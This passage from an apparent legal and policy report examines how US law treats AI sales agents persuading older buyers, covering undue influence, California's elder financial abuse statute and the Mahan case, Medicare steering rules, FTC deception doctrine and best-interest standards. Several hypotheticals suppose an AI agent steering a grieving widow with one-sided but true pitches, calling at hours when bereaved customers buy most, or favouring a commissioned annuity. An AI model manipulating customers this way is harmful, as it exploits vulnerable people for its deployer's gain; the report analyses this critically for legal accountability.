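When a broker's agent sells an insurer's product, as in Medicare, the broker's pressure will generally count as the insurer's own if the broker acts for the insurer. If it doesn't, section 177 of the Restatement still allows the customer to undo the contract, unless the insurer gave value or materially relied on the contract in good faith and without reason to know of the pressure. An insurer that receives the broker's transcripts with the application would find it harder to say it had no reason to know.

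### What a transcript proves

Lawsuits about undue influence often depend on two people's memories of a private conversation, and an older plaintiff's memory is easy to attack. A full transcript removes much of that disadvantage. In Ruth's case, it would show when each call took place, who made it, how often the agent mentioned midnight, and what the agent said when she brought up her daughter. Several of the seven signs can be identified from the transcript alone.

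The same transcript could also defeat her claim if it shows that the agent explained the withdrawal charge twice and that she said she understood. Her lawyer would then have to argue that she was grieving and exhausted, which a written record conveys poorly. The audio would be better evidence because transcription software may omit slurred speech or a long silence before "yes". Even a perfect recording can't show whether the agent convinced her or wore her down.

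Access to the record may matter as much as its contents. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, the tribunal might have had to choose between Moffatt's account and the airline's. People rarely record their phone calls, so Ruth would depend on the insurer's copy. If the insurer failed to produce it without a good reason, a court might assume that the recording would have helped her. The tribunal made a similar assumption when Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been.

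The deployer's other records could reveal more than the call itself. In the case of the pregnant widow, the court had to infer from the timing that her husband's relatives had chosen a moment when she was weak. An insurer's test results might show directly that it had compared sales at different hours and found that recently bereaved customers bought most after ten at night. If the insurer then scheduled its calls for that time, Ruth's lawyer would have evidence that it chose the hour deliberately, even though no one at the company had heard of her.

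## Can elder financial exploitation law reach a legitimate seller?

California's elder abuse statute can reach a legitimate seller. It applies to companies as well as to relatives and caregivers, and an appeal court has let an older couple use it against licensed insurance agents. It can also offer a buyer more than contract law does, because she can claim damages and lawyer's fees as well as try to undo the sale. But the couple accused the agents of lies and forged signatures, so their case is a weaker guide to an AI sales agent that steers people without deceiving them.

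### What California counts as financial abuse

Elder financial exploitation, which California calls financial abuse, is the wrongful taking or use of an older person's money or property. Under section 15610.30 of the California Welfare and Institutions Code, a person or entity commits it by taking, obtaining or keeping an elder's property for a wrongful use, with intent to defraud, or by undue influence. Helping someone else do this also counts.

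California law defines an elder as any resident aged 65 or over. A healthy retired accountant therefore qualifies on her 65th birthday, without having to show that her memory or judgement has declined. Her condition still matters if she claims undue influence, because her vulnerability is one of the factors a court must weigh.

A use is wrongful if the seller "knew or should have known" that its conduct was likely to harm the elder, even if the seller meant no harm. Justice Streeter explained in *Mahan v. Charles W. Chan Ins. Agency, Inc.* (2017) that the law was once much narrower. In the 1980s and 1990s, it covered only "fiduciary abuse", a term aimed at people who misuse a position of trust. The legislature replaced that term in 1998 and in 2004 gave victims of financial abuse their own right to sue.

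The largest change came in 2008. Until then, a victim had to show that the other party acted in bad faith. Legislators replaced this requirement with the "should have known" test, which let courts consider what a reasonable person would have realised about the effect on the elder. They also added undue influence as a separate ground, because supporters said that people often exploit elders in ways the older grounds missed.

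Other states and the federal government use their own definitions, and some are narrower. For example, a state may require the victim to be impaired as well as old, or require proof that the other party acted knowingly. The same sale could therefore give a customer a claim in California but not in a neighboring state.

### The Mahans' life insurance

*Mahan* is the clearest test of the statute against a licensed commercial seller. The account below comes from the couple's allegations, which the court had to assume were true because the case had not reached trial.

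In the mid-1990s, Fred and Martha Mahan bought two life insurance policies for their children's benefit. The policies would pay out once both parents had died, however long they lived. Their daughter Maureen owned one policy, and a family trust that she ran owned the other. The couple gave the trust enough cash to pay the premiums for many years.

By 2013 Fred, an 82-year-old lawyer at the end of his career, was growing confused, and his wife Martha had Alzheimer's disease. Charles Chan's insurance agency helped Fred insure the family home, won his confidence and then offered to review the life insurance. The agents soon discovered that both Fred and Martha had cognitive problems. They told Fred that he could use the cash value in the old policies to get much more cover for the same $14,000 a year.

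That was untrue. Insurers rejected the first applications, citing Martha's cognitive disorder and Fred's abnormal laboratory results. The agents then applied for a policy on Fred alone, which was bound to cost far more. Fred signed blank forms, and the agents filled them in afterwards. They kept Maureen out of the discussions, then hurried her into signing pages her father had already signed, knowing she would follow his lead.

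In September 2013, the insurer Transamerica issued the new policy.

| | The two original policies | The new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lives insured | Fred and Martha | Fred only |
| Death benefit | $1,140,000 in total | $1,174,100 |
| Yearly premium | $14,000 in total | $101,500 |
| Initial payment in 2013 | None | $251,304 |
| Cover ends | When both have died | On Fred's 91st birthday |

To raise the initial payment, the family surrendered one of the old policies for about $141,000, sold $43,000 of stock and borrowed about $68,000 against the other policy. Transamerica had offered an option with a smaller first payment, which would have made the surrender unnecessary, but the agents, whose commission was about $100,000, never mentioned it.

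The new policy would pay slightly more than the two old ones combined if Fred died before 91, and nothing if he lived longer. The trust could not afford the premiums, so the couple had to sell assets to support it. Fred had not understood that this would cost them more than $800,000. When he and Maureen questioned the premiums in December 2014, Chan suggested that Fred borrow against his real estate.

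### Why the court let the claim proceed

The agents replied that the couple had lost nothing because the trust had paid for the policy and the commission, and that the trust could not sue for elder abuse because it "is not 65 years old". The trial court agreed and dismissed the couple's claims, reasoning that they had voluntarily given money to the trust for their children's benefit.

The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The statute covers the loss of "any property right", including a loss through an agreement or a gift, and the court found no requirement that the money pass directly from the elder to the seller. The Mahans had paid far more into the trust than they had planned. They had also lost lifelong insurance that they could never buy again at their age and in their health.

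It made no difference who had paid the commission. Streeter cited earlier cases in which courts accepted claims over a finder's fee from a lender and over commissions on replacement insurance policies. This matters for AI sales agents because customers rarely pay the broker directly. In Medicare and life insurance, the insurer usually pays the commission.

The court also found enough to suggest that the agents should have foreseen the harm. They knew about the couple's condition and the purpose of the old policies, and Chan's remark about real estate implied that he expected Fred to need more money. Streeter compared the scheme to churning, in which a seller replaces one product with another mainly to earn a new commission. The facts also fit undue influence, because the couple were in cognitive decline, the agents relied on their standing as experts and acted with haste and secrecy, and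 the result was very unfair.

The decision allowed the claim to proceed but did not establish that the agents had done anything wrong. The court said they could still argue that the couple had freely chosen to support the trust.

### Selling without lies

The statutory test for wrongful use does not require deceit, although the Mahans alleged it. Ruth Lowe, the hypothetical widow, bought a poor annuity from an insurer's voice agent. Her purchase probably stands under contract law because the agent was truthful and did not hurry her.

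If Ruth lives in California, she has another argument under the statute. She is over 65, the insurer is an "entity", and it obtained her money through an agreement. She would have to show that the insurer should have known the sale was likely to harm her. The insurer's transcripts recorded that she had just lost her husband, and if her application stated her savings, the insurer could also see that she was locking up three-quarters of them for ten years.

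The insurer would answer that Ruth received a real annuity in return, and that selling a below-average product is not abuse. *Mahan* gives a court little help in choosing between the two sides' arguments, because the Mahans' loss was so extreme. A claim over an annuity that paid slightly less than its rivals would probably fail. Ruth's claim is stronger because of the withdrawal charge and the share of her savings involved, but it is still uncertain.

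A deployer gains little by leaving its transcripts unread, because the "should have known" test lets a court ask what a reasonable seller would have learned from them.

In *Paslay v. State Farm* (2016), the court held that breaking a contract is wrongful under elder financial abuse law only if the company knows, or reasonably should know, that the breach is harmful. Advocate Magazine's *Financial elder abuse and insurance* cites the case and argues that an insurer with a customer's age on file should realise that withholding benefits she is owed is likely to harm her. That is reasonable for unpaid benefits, which would harm almost anyone. Courts could go too far if they reasoned the same way about sales, because they might treat a date of birth as evidence of weakness, although healthy older adults are not clearly easier to persuade than younger people.

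The statute seems to fit sales of life insurance and annuities better than the Medicare calls that AI agents already handle. Many Medicare plans have no monthly premium, so a customer may lose no money on the day an agent steers her into the wrong one. Her loss comes later, perhaps as a bill from a cardiologist outside the plan's network. The Court of Appeal read "property" broadly in *Mahan*, but that case involved insurance worth about $1 million and large sums of cash.

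The rule on assisting financial exploitation may matter to companies that build AI sales agents for others. In *Mahan*, one group of defendants mostly worked behind the scenes, designing the sale while Chan's agency dealt with Fred, and the court let the claim against them proceed too. A supplier that writes a deployer's sales script and reviews its calls has a similar role. A supplier that only licenses a synthetic voice is much less involved in the sale and could more plausibly argue that it had no reason to expect harm.

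California also requires anyone who sells insurance to a person aged 65 or over to deal with them honestly, fairly and in good faith, as Streeter noted. The Court of Appeal declined to decide whether a buyer can sue directly for a breach of this duty, so the duty may be useful mainly to regulators.

Older customers had brought such claims against insurers before *Mahan*, including a 2006 class action that accused an insurer of deceptive annuity sales to older people. The claims have continued since, and the code's online edition lists related federal cases against Transamerica Life from 2020, Bank of America from 2024 and Jackson National Life from 2025. The list shows that large, licensed companies face these claims, but it does not include outcomes, so it cannot be used to determine how often the companies win.

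### What an older buyer can recover

The most useful remedy may be the payment of legal costs. If a bad sale costs a retired teacher $15,000, a lawyer might charge more than that to take the case to trial, so without help she would be wise to drop it. In 1991, California's legislature found that victims of elder abuse were bringing few civil cases. It responded with extra remedies for physical abuse and neglect, and extended a similar scheme to financial abuse in 2004.

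An elder who proves financial abuse is entitled to reasonable attorney's fees and costs. The elder needs to show only that the abuse was more likely than not, whereas a victim of physical abuse or neglect must meet a higher standard to recover fees. Since 2007, elders alleging financial abuse have also been able to ask a court to freeze the defendant's assets before judgment, so that the money is still there if they win.

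Heavier remedies, such as punitive damages, require clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted with recklessness, oppression, fraud or malice. This could be hard to prove against a company whose software behaved in a way nobody intended. It would be easier if the company had kept using a script after its own tests showed that the script sold best to confused callers.

Courts disagree about whether the statute creates a separate right to sue or only adds remedies to existing claims, such as fraud and negligence. The Court of Appeal did not need to settle this in *Mahan*, because the couple had properly alleged several other wrongs. The answer could determine whether Ruth can sue, because a truthful agent may have committed no other wrong.

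Some states also set higher civil penalties for deceptive or unfair selling when the victims are older. The state usually collects these penalties, so they do little for an individual buyer. But where the law counts each violation separately, a seller can face very large penalties if its AI sales agent repeats one unlawful line to thousands of people.

### Who reports the seller?

Lawsuits come after the loss, but a second set of rules tries to stop exploitation while it is happening by getting people who handle older customers' money to report suspected exploitation. Many of these reports go to adult protective services, the state and local agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults. Some states require certain professionals to report. The Senior Safe Act, a 2018 federal law, protects financial firms and their trained staff from lawsuits over reports made in good faith.

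Brokerage firms are also subject to rules from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. Rule 4512 requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, whom it may call if it suspects exploitation or impairment. Rule 2165 lets a firm place a temporary hold on a customer's payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over. State securities regulators have written a model act that combines reporting with holds. USC lists section 15630.2 of the Welfare and Institutions Code as California's law on holds by broker-dealers.

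These rules work best against an outsider. If Ruth suddenly asked her broker to wire $150,000 to a man she had met online, the broker could delay the payment and phone her daughter. But when the firm's own sales agent persuades her to buy something, the rules rely on the firm's employees to suspect a sale that the firm profits from. An honest compliance officer can still question the sale, but employees are slow to suspect their own firm of exploiting a customer.

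The Mahans' case shows how easily a warning can be wasted. More than one insurer rejected an application partly because of Martha's cognitive disorder, so these companies had evidence that somebody was trying to sell new life insurance to a woman with dementia. They used that information to decide whether to insure her. A call to Maureen might have exposed the plan, but the agents who dealt with the family had strong incentives not to call her.

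Software widens the gap because reporting rules depend on a person noticing that something is wrong, such as a bank teller who sees a customer trembling as she withdraws cash. If an AI agent handles the whole sale, there may be no such person. FINRA's rules apply to brokerage firms, so they generally don't cover a Medicare broker or an insurer selling a fixed annuity.

### The Senate's work in 2026

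Congress has paid more attention to older people and AI this year, but mainly to crime and companionship. In February, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the two senior members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, warned the Federal Trade Commission that older adults could be more easily confused and deceived by chatbots. On 29 July, the committee held a hearing, its staff published a report, and two of its members wrote to AI companies.

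The staff report, *Artificial Intelligence & Older Americans* (2026), covers fraud and the benefits of AI but not lawful selling by AI. It cites $893 million in reported losses from AI-enabled scams in 2025, for Americans of all ages. The committee has not formally adopted the report's recommendations. An older customer facing a pushy seller could still use some of its advice, such as treating pressure to act immediately as a warning sign and talking to someone she trusts before she pays. Checking that an adviser is registered, which the report also recommends, would not help her because a legitimate seller passes that check.

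The report has the same gap in its discussion of companion devices. It describes ElliQ, a talking companion that New York State placed with more than 800 older residents, as a success against loneliness. Users interacted with it more than 30 times a day. A device that lonely people talk to that often would be an effective way to sell them things, but the staff did not consider what should happen if a company added paid offers to such a device.

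The hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026) also focused on fraud. A doctor, a scam victim, a banking executive, a lawyer and a consumer advocate testified, but no AI developer did.

Senators Gillibrand and Kelly wrote to AI developers to ask how many users are over 65, 75 and 85, whether the companies track financial losses, how they allow for cognitive impairment, when a human steps in, and whether relatives can receive a warning. These are good questions for any deployer of an AI sales agent, but the letters concern AI companions and do not ask about advertising or sales. Senator Gillibrand's office lists nine recipients, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, but not Amazon or any insurance broker. The senators asked for answers by 31 August 2026, and no company appears to have published a reply.

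Kelly has also sponsored two bills. He introduced the *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 24 June with Senators Scott and Marshall, and it went to the Senate's health committee. According to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, the bill would have the National Academies, which advise the government on science, study how older adults use AI and what risks they face, including overreliance. AARP and the American Medical Association support it. The bill would place no duties on sellers, but the study could supply some of the missing evidence on how older people respond to persuasion by AI if the researchers chose to look at sales.

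The second bill, the *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, goes much further. Kelly and Senator Justice's bill would require companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from exploiting age-related cognitive limits, discouraging users from seeking help from relatives, or urging them to continue after they try to leave. These protections would apply to users of every age, despite the bill's name. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce them, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation. A company would normally get 60 days to correct a first violation. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told the July hearing that the bill would be "absolutely a positive step forward", according to Senator Kelly's office.

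The bill's effect on AI sales agents would depend on its definitions, which exclude software that gives only "predetermined or contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics beyond a narrow purpose. A general shopping assistant probably would not fall within this exception, but a Medicare screening agent might, although it is unclear how much freedom "contextualized" allows.

The bill also has special rules for "high-stakes decisions", which include investing money. If Ruth asked a covered agent for advice about an annuity, it would have to tell her that it is not a licensed professional and that she should check its information with a trusted person, a caregiver or a professional. This requirement is sensible, but in the e-book experiment, a warning and labels did not clearly reduce an assistant's influence. The bill does not address steering, so an agent could make every required disclosure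 and still describe its owner's annuity more favorably than competing ones.

The bill's privacy rules could make undue persuasion harder to prove. A company could keep a conversation about a high-stakes decision only for certain purposes, such as providing the service, preventing abuse or complying with another law, and would have to let users delete their conversation history. These rules protect people who confide in a chatbot, but a buyer might lose the best evidence of how the agent persuaded her if she cleared her history or the seller had no permitted reason to keep the conversation.

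The U.S. Senate referred this bill to its commerce committee on 23 July. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. The Aging Committee has meanwhile turned to caregivers of older adults, with a hearing on AI and caregiving that Scott chaired on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

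## What do United States marketing rules require of an AI sales agent?

American marketing rules mostly govern how an AI sales agent contacts customers and whether its claims are true, and they place fewer limits on how it persuades people. The main exceptions are the rules for Medicare plans, which agents may not sell by steering or pressure, and for annuities and securities, where a recommendation has to serve the buyer's interest. Regulators wrote those rules for licensed people and firms, so how they apply to software is sometimes unclear.

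Suppose Ruth Lowe, the invented 79-year-old widow, fills in a web form in November 2026 to ask about Medicare plans. The next day, a broker's voice agent calls her, asks about her doctors and medicines, and transfers her to a licensed human. The human then enrols her in a plan.

### Permission to call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024) that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Telemarketers therefore need a person's prior written consent before an AI agent calls that person, unless an exemption applies. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes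 that this requirement applies even when a live employee controls the voice, so telemarketers can't avoid it by having someone supervise the call.

Ruth's consent through the web form is valid only if the form clearly stated that she was agreeing to sales calls with an artificial voice. A line such as "an adviser may contact you" would not be enough. She can sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the broker knowingly broke the law, so a business that makes thousands of such calls could owe large sums.

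Courts might not enforce the requirement to get consent in writing. The Act requires only "prior express consent", as quoted in a later FCC proposal, and the FCC's rules add that telemarketers must get it in writing. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A court could therefore accept spoken consent, though it would be harder for a court to find that a synthetic voice isn't an artificial voice under the Act.

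The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, also requires written agreement before a sales call that delivers a prerecorded message. An agent that composes each sentence as it speaks is better described as "artificial" than as "prerecorded". The rule's other duties apply regardless of the type of voice. Callers must promptly say who they are and that they are selling something, and must stop calling anyone who asks them to. They generally may not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. without the person's consent, so an unrequested sales call to Ruth at 11 p.m. could be unlawful even if the sale itself was valid. The rule largely exempts state-regulated insurers, but it covers outside telemarketers that call on their behalf.

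Medicare has its own permission rule for both human and AI callers. According to the government's *Marketing rules for Medicare health & drug plans*, plans and their agents may call or text only existing members and people who have agreed to receive calls or texts.

These consent rules mostly do not apply when the customer makes the call. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts whoever starts the call, and the Telemarketing Sales Rule exempts most calls that people make in response to general advertising. eHealth's agent started out answering such calls. If the agent called Ruth back the next day, the broker would need her consent.

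### Telling her that the caller is software

No general federal law requires a business to say that its caller is a machine. FCC rules make an artificial voice name the business at the start of a message, which isn't the same thing. In 2024 the FCC proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new transparency requirements for them, but a proposal binds nobody. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) explains that the FTC Act requires disclosure when a customer would not expect a chatbot and its presence is likely to affect her choice. Four states have more specific laws on bots in commerce:

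| State | When the seller must disclose | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | Whenever a bot used in trade or commerce may mislead a consumer into thinking it is human | Sets no particular moment in the conversation |
| New Jersey | At the start, when a bot takes part in selling or advertising | Covers only merchandise and real estate |
| Utah | When the consumer asks; at the start, for state-regulated professionals in high-risk conversations | Most buyers have to ask |
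| California | When the seller intends to mislead someone about the bot's identity, in order to deceive her and encourage a purchase | Intent is hard to prove, and the law covers bots online, not on the phone |

Maine's law would help Ruth most. It has been in force since September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, and nobody has to prove that the voice fooled a customer. Utah has extended the duty to answer when a customer asks whether they are talking to AI, and it now covers any supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. That helps people who already suspect something, but a caller who has hardly heard of chatbots is unlikely to ask.

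Newer laws may not close the gap, because some of them concern companionship rather than selling. Eleven states, including New York, Georgia and Oregon, had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers systems that form a "sustained human-like relationship with a user" but not those that only provide customer service (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026). A companion device that also carried paid offers might still be covered, because it would do more than serve customers.

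The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws, so far without a statute. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the U.S. attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. According to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the order also told the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" state laws and the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC had already raised the idea of overriding state law that September, and California's attorney general and 23 others objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

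Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were still the order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers but keep state rules for businesses that deploy AI. Bot-disclosure laws would probably survive the Act because they apply to the business that uses the bot.

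Medicare Advantage insurers may have a stronger argument against state disclosure laws. The Medicare statute already overrides state law on these plans, except for rules on licensing and solvency. An insurer could argue that the override covers a law like Maine's, though that law applies to every kind of commerce and isn't aimed at Medicare plans in particular. A broker that sells across the country would gain little from making this argument, since one sentence at the start of each call would satisfy all four states.

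### Why a true but one-sided pitch may be lawful

Suppose the broker's software discusses the plans as well as screening. It accurately tells Ruth that one plan covers dental work and that many of her neighbours chose it. It describes each of the other plans in a flat sentence and adds that that plan "isn't for everyone".

The FTC Act bans deceptive practices, which include any representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to her decision. When a seller targets a particular group, such as older people, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. A Medicare broker's pitch therefore has to be clear to a reasonable person of Medicare age. The FTC would normally judge a general shopping assistant's pitch by its effect on shoppers of all ages.

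This helps Ruth less than it might seem to, because a reasonable older customer may understand the pitch. The people most at risk are those in early cognitive decline, and a seller that treats every caller alike hasn't targeted them. The FTC would have a better case against a broker that used its own test results to seek out confused callers.

The larger obstacle is that the agent has said nothing false. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) describes several limits on the deception test. The FTC generally doesn't act against honestly stated opinions or puffery, which is obvious exaggeration that buyers discount. To rely on an implied claim that isn't clear from the words themselves, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers took that meaning. In cases about omissions, it may also have to show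 what consumers expected.

The FTC could argue that the agent implied an even-handed comparison. To prove it, investigators could play recordings to people of Ruth's age and ask whether they thought the agent had treated the plans equally. This is feasible, but it would be much easier to challenge a checkable claim, such as "I have compared every plan in your county", if the agent had compared only three.

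The Act also bans unfair practices, even when they involve no deception. The FTC has to show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Steering is hard to fit to each part of this test. Ruth's loss might be an unexpected bill months later, and the agent's quick answers have some value. The broker would argue that she could have avoided the loss by checking the official Medicare website. Salvi and colleagues' experiment weakens that defence, because most shoppers didn't notice the steering and so had little reason to guard against it.

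### The FTC's proposed statement on steering

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that could make the steering of AI outputs easier to challenge. The statement is chiefly about ideological bias, but its reasoning applies more widely. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the FTC's view that companies are likely to deceive people if they steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" without adequate disclosure. This applies whatever the motive, including profit. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the statement could also create risks for businesses that deploy or adapt someone else's model, as most businesses using AI sales agents do.

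Under this approach, the FTC would start by assuming that people expect an AI system to pursue their objectives. This would shift the burden of proof, which Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) calls the most substantive change in the proposal. The shift would matter most for shopping assistants that look like the customer's own adviser, and least for an agent that openly represents one insurer.

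Sayyed objects that the FTC infers this expectation from advertising slogans, with no evidence of what consumers believe. The FTC does cite evidence that people rarely check AI answers, but that shows they rely on the answers, not what they think the system is for. His criticism is persuasive for general chatbots, which must balance many aims. It is less persuasive for a shopping assistant that favours a product in return for payment, since a survey could easily establish whether shoppers expect that.

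Even if the FTC adopts the statement, a seller could comply by disclosing the steering clearly and repeatedly. Labels had no clear effect on choices in the e-book experiment, so these disclosures might not change much about what people buy.

The FTC has shown little interest in new AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) quotes the head of its consumer protection bureau as saying there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the rules it was preparing. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused of helping people write false product reviews.

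The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned what companies claimed about their own software. Sayyed lists actions against DoNotPay, which had advertised a substitute for a lawyer, and Evolv, which sells weapons detectors. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, a seller of conversational sales agents, accusing it of misleading the small businesses that bought the software, not the people the software called. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over claims about the accuracy of its hospital software. No FTC or state case so far appears to be based on an AI agent pressuring or steering a shopper with true statements.

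Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, the FTC Act applies to the business of insurance only where state law does not regulate it, and every state regulates insurance. If a life insurer's agent misleads Ruth, a state insurance department is more likely to act than the FTC.

### What Medicare's rules add

Medicare's marketing rules come closer to regulating persuasion. An agent or broker who meets a customer may not steer her towards a particular plan, pressure her to join one, or ask her to sign before she is ready. These bans apply even when the agent says nothing false, so the one-sided comparison that may be legal under the FTC Act could still break Medicare's rules.

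"Steer" is hard to define because recommending a plan is a large part of a broker's job. A sensible reading would cover recommendations that follow the seller's interest rather than the customer's needs. Regulators could test for this more easily in an AI agent than in a human broker. They could present the agent with the same invented customer many times, change only the commission on each plan, and see whether its advice changes.

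Several other rules limit what the agent can do during Ruth's call:

- Before it discusses specific benefits, it must say how many organisations and plans it represents, and refer her to Medicare's own website or helpline. A broker can move this notice past the opening questions, but not past the start of the pitch.
- It may not ask for her bank or card details just to give a quote, or ask her to pay over the phone.
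- It may not offer cash, free meals or a gift worth more than $15 as a reason to join.
- It may not use the call to sell her an annuity or life insurance, even if it remembers from an earlier conversation that she has savings to invest.

Morgan Lewis' *Medicare Advantage Agent and Broker Agreements* (2026) explains that these duties apply not only to insurers but also to third-party marketing organisations, meaning anyone paid to find leads, market, sell or enrol as part of the process of enrolling someone. A broker clearly qualifies, and a software supplier paid for each lead its AI agent produces might too. A supplier that charges a flat fee for a synthetic voice seems less likely to qualify, because its role is closer to a telephone company's.

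The most prominent steering case involves human brokers rather than software. In May 2025 the US Department of Justice joined a whistleblower's lawsuit against three large insurers and three large brokers, including eHealth. The department alleged that between 2016 and 2021 the insurers paid the brokers kickbacks disguised as marketing fees, and that in return the brokers steered customers to those insurers' plans and blocked sales of others. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and the court heard that request in January 2026.

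A broker that gave an AI agent the same priorities would have to put them into its instructions, its training data or the list of plans it can see. That would leave better evidence than spoken instructions to sales staff. Brokers also still have a motive, because in August 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down limits on what insurers pay them. The court held that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, had no power to set those limits.

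### Does a screening agent need a licence?

States require anyone who sells Medicare plans to hold a licence, and software can't take the licensing exam. Brokers therefore have the software transfer customers to a licensed human, who does the selling. Whether this satisfies the licensing requirement depends on what the software says before the transfer.

Most states follow a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state insurance regulators. It requires a licence to sell, solicit or negotiate insurance. Soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company, and negotiating includes advising a buyer about the terms of a policy. Three things the agent might say to Ruth would probably get different answers:

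- "Which medicines do you take?" This collects facts, as an unlicensed assistant in a broker's office might, and probably needs no licence.
- "Some plans in your area cover dental work. Shall I put you through to a licensed agent?" This is doubtful. It encourages her to continue but names no company. If the software belongs to a single insurer, though, she can guess which company it means.
- "The Gold plan would suit you, and you should join before 7 December." This is soliciting by any ordinary reading.

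Medicare uses a different test. Morgan Lewis explains that CMS treats a message as marketing if it deals with matters such as benefits or premiums and is intended to influence someone's choice of plan. The remark about dental work could therefore count as marketing even if a state decided that the software was not soliciting.

A broker could also argue that its own licence covers the software. Insurers and brokers already sell policies through websites without a licensed person handling each sale, and regulators treat the website as the firm's tool. A voice agent that reads out fixed text is much like a website. The case for requiring a licensed person to take responsibility is stronger when the software answers Ruth's worries in its own words, because it is then doing what the state tests human agents on. State regulators could settle this by making a licensed individual responsible for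 everything the software says, much as licensed agencies already have to designate a responsible individual.

### Keeping a record of the call

CMS requires brokers to record marketing, sales and enrolment calls. A new rule for plans that begin in 2027, which has applied to marketing since 1 October 2026, cuts the time brokers must keep marketing and sales calls from ten years to six (Allton, 2026, *Keep the transcript; Don’t delete the audio*). They must keep the audio for the first three years, after which a complete and accurate transcript is enough. They must still keep enrolment records for ten years.

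CMS estimated that a typical agent would save about $67 a year by deleting the audio. It also acknowledged that a transcript does not capture tone, which people often dispute when a customer says she felt pushed. Losing the audio could matter more for older customers, because a family may not recognise a parent's decline until years after the sale, when the recording that might have shown her hesitating could be gone.

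The rule doesn't specify which retention period applies to calls like Ruth's, where screening, selling and enrolment happen in one conversation. When agents asked CMS, it replied that the question was outside the scope of the rule. Allton advises them to keep everything. He also points out that many note-taking tools produce a summary, which doesn't count as a transcript. This matters especially for an AI sales agent, because a summary written by the same company's software could leave out the sentence that persuaded Ruth.

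### Best-interest rules for annuities and securities

Unlike Medicare's marketing rules, the rules for some financial products explicitly require the seller to recommend something that serves the buyer. These rules differ by product, and they apply to the business behind an AI agent rather than to the software.

| Product | Main standard | Who is responsible for an AI agent's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
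| Fixed annuity | State rules, mostly based on a 2020 model regulation | The licensed seller, or the insurer if no licensed seller takes part |
| Securities, including variable annuities | Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule in force since 2020 | The brokerage firm |
| Medicare plan | Bans on steering and pressure; state law may also require a broker who represents the customer to act in her interest | The plan and its broker |

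The annuity rule would help Ruth, whose annuity tied up most of her savings for ten years. Under the model regulation, the seller must consider facts such as her age, income and need for ready cash, have a reasonable basis for the recommendation, and not put its own financial interest ahead of hers. The insurer's agent sold her the annuity with no human involved, so the regulation treats the insurer as the seller. The sale looks hard to defend under it, although contract law would probably let the sale stand. But the regulation doesn't give her a right to sue, so she would have to complain to her state's insurance department and hope that it acted.

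Regulation Best Interest sets a similar standard for brokerage firms that recommend securities to ordinary investors. FINRA reminded these firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A firm is therefore still responsible for a bad recommendation when software made it.

Both duties depend on whether the agent made a recommendation. A deployer could tell its software never to say "I recommend" and still let it favour one annuity. Regulators look at substance as well as wording, so a suggestion that fits Ruth's circumstances and leads her to buy would probably count as a recommendation. If the agent only gave slanted answers to her questions, that would be harder to classify.

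In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule that addressed this problem more directly. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, whether or not the software recommended anything. The Commission withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

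## How do rules outside the United States protect consumers made vulnerable by age?

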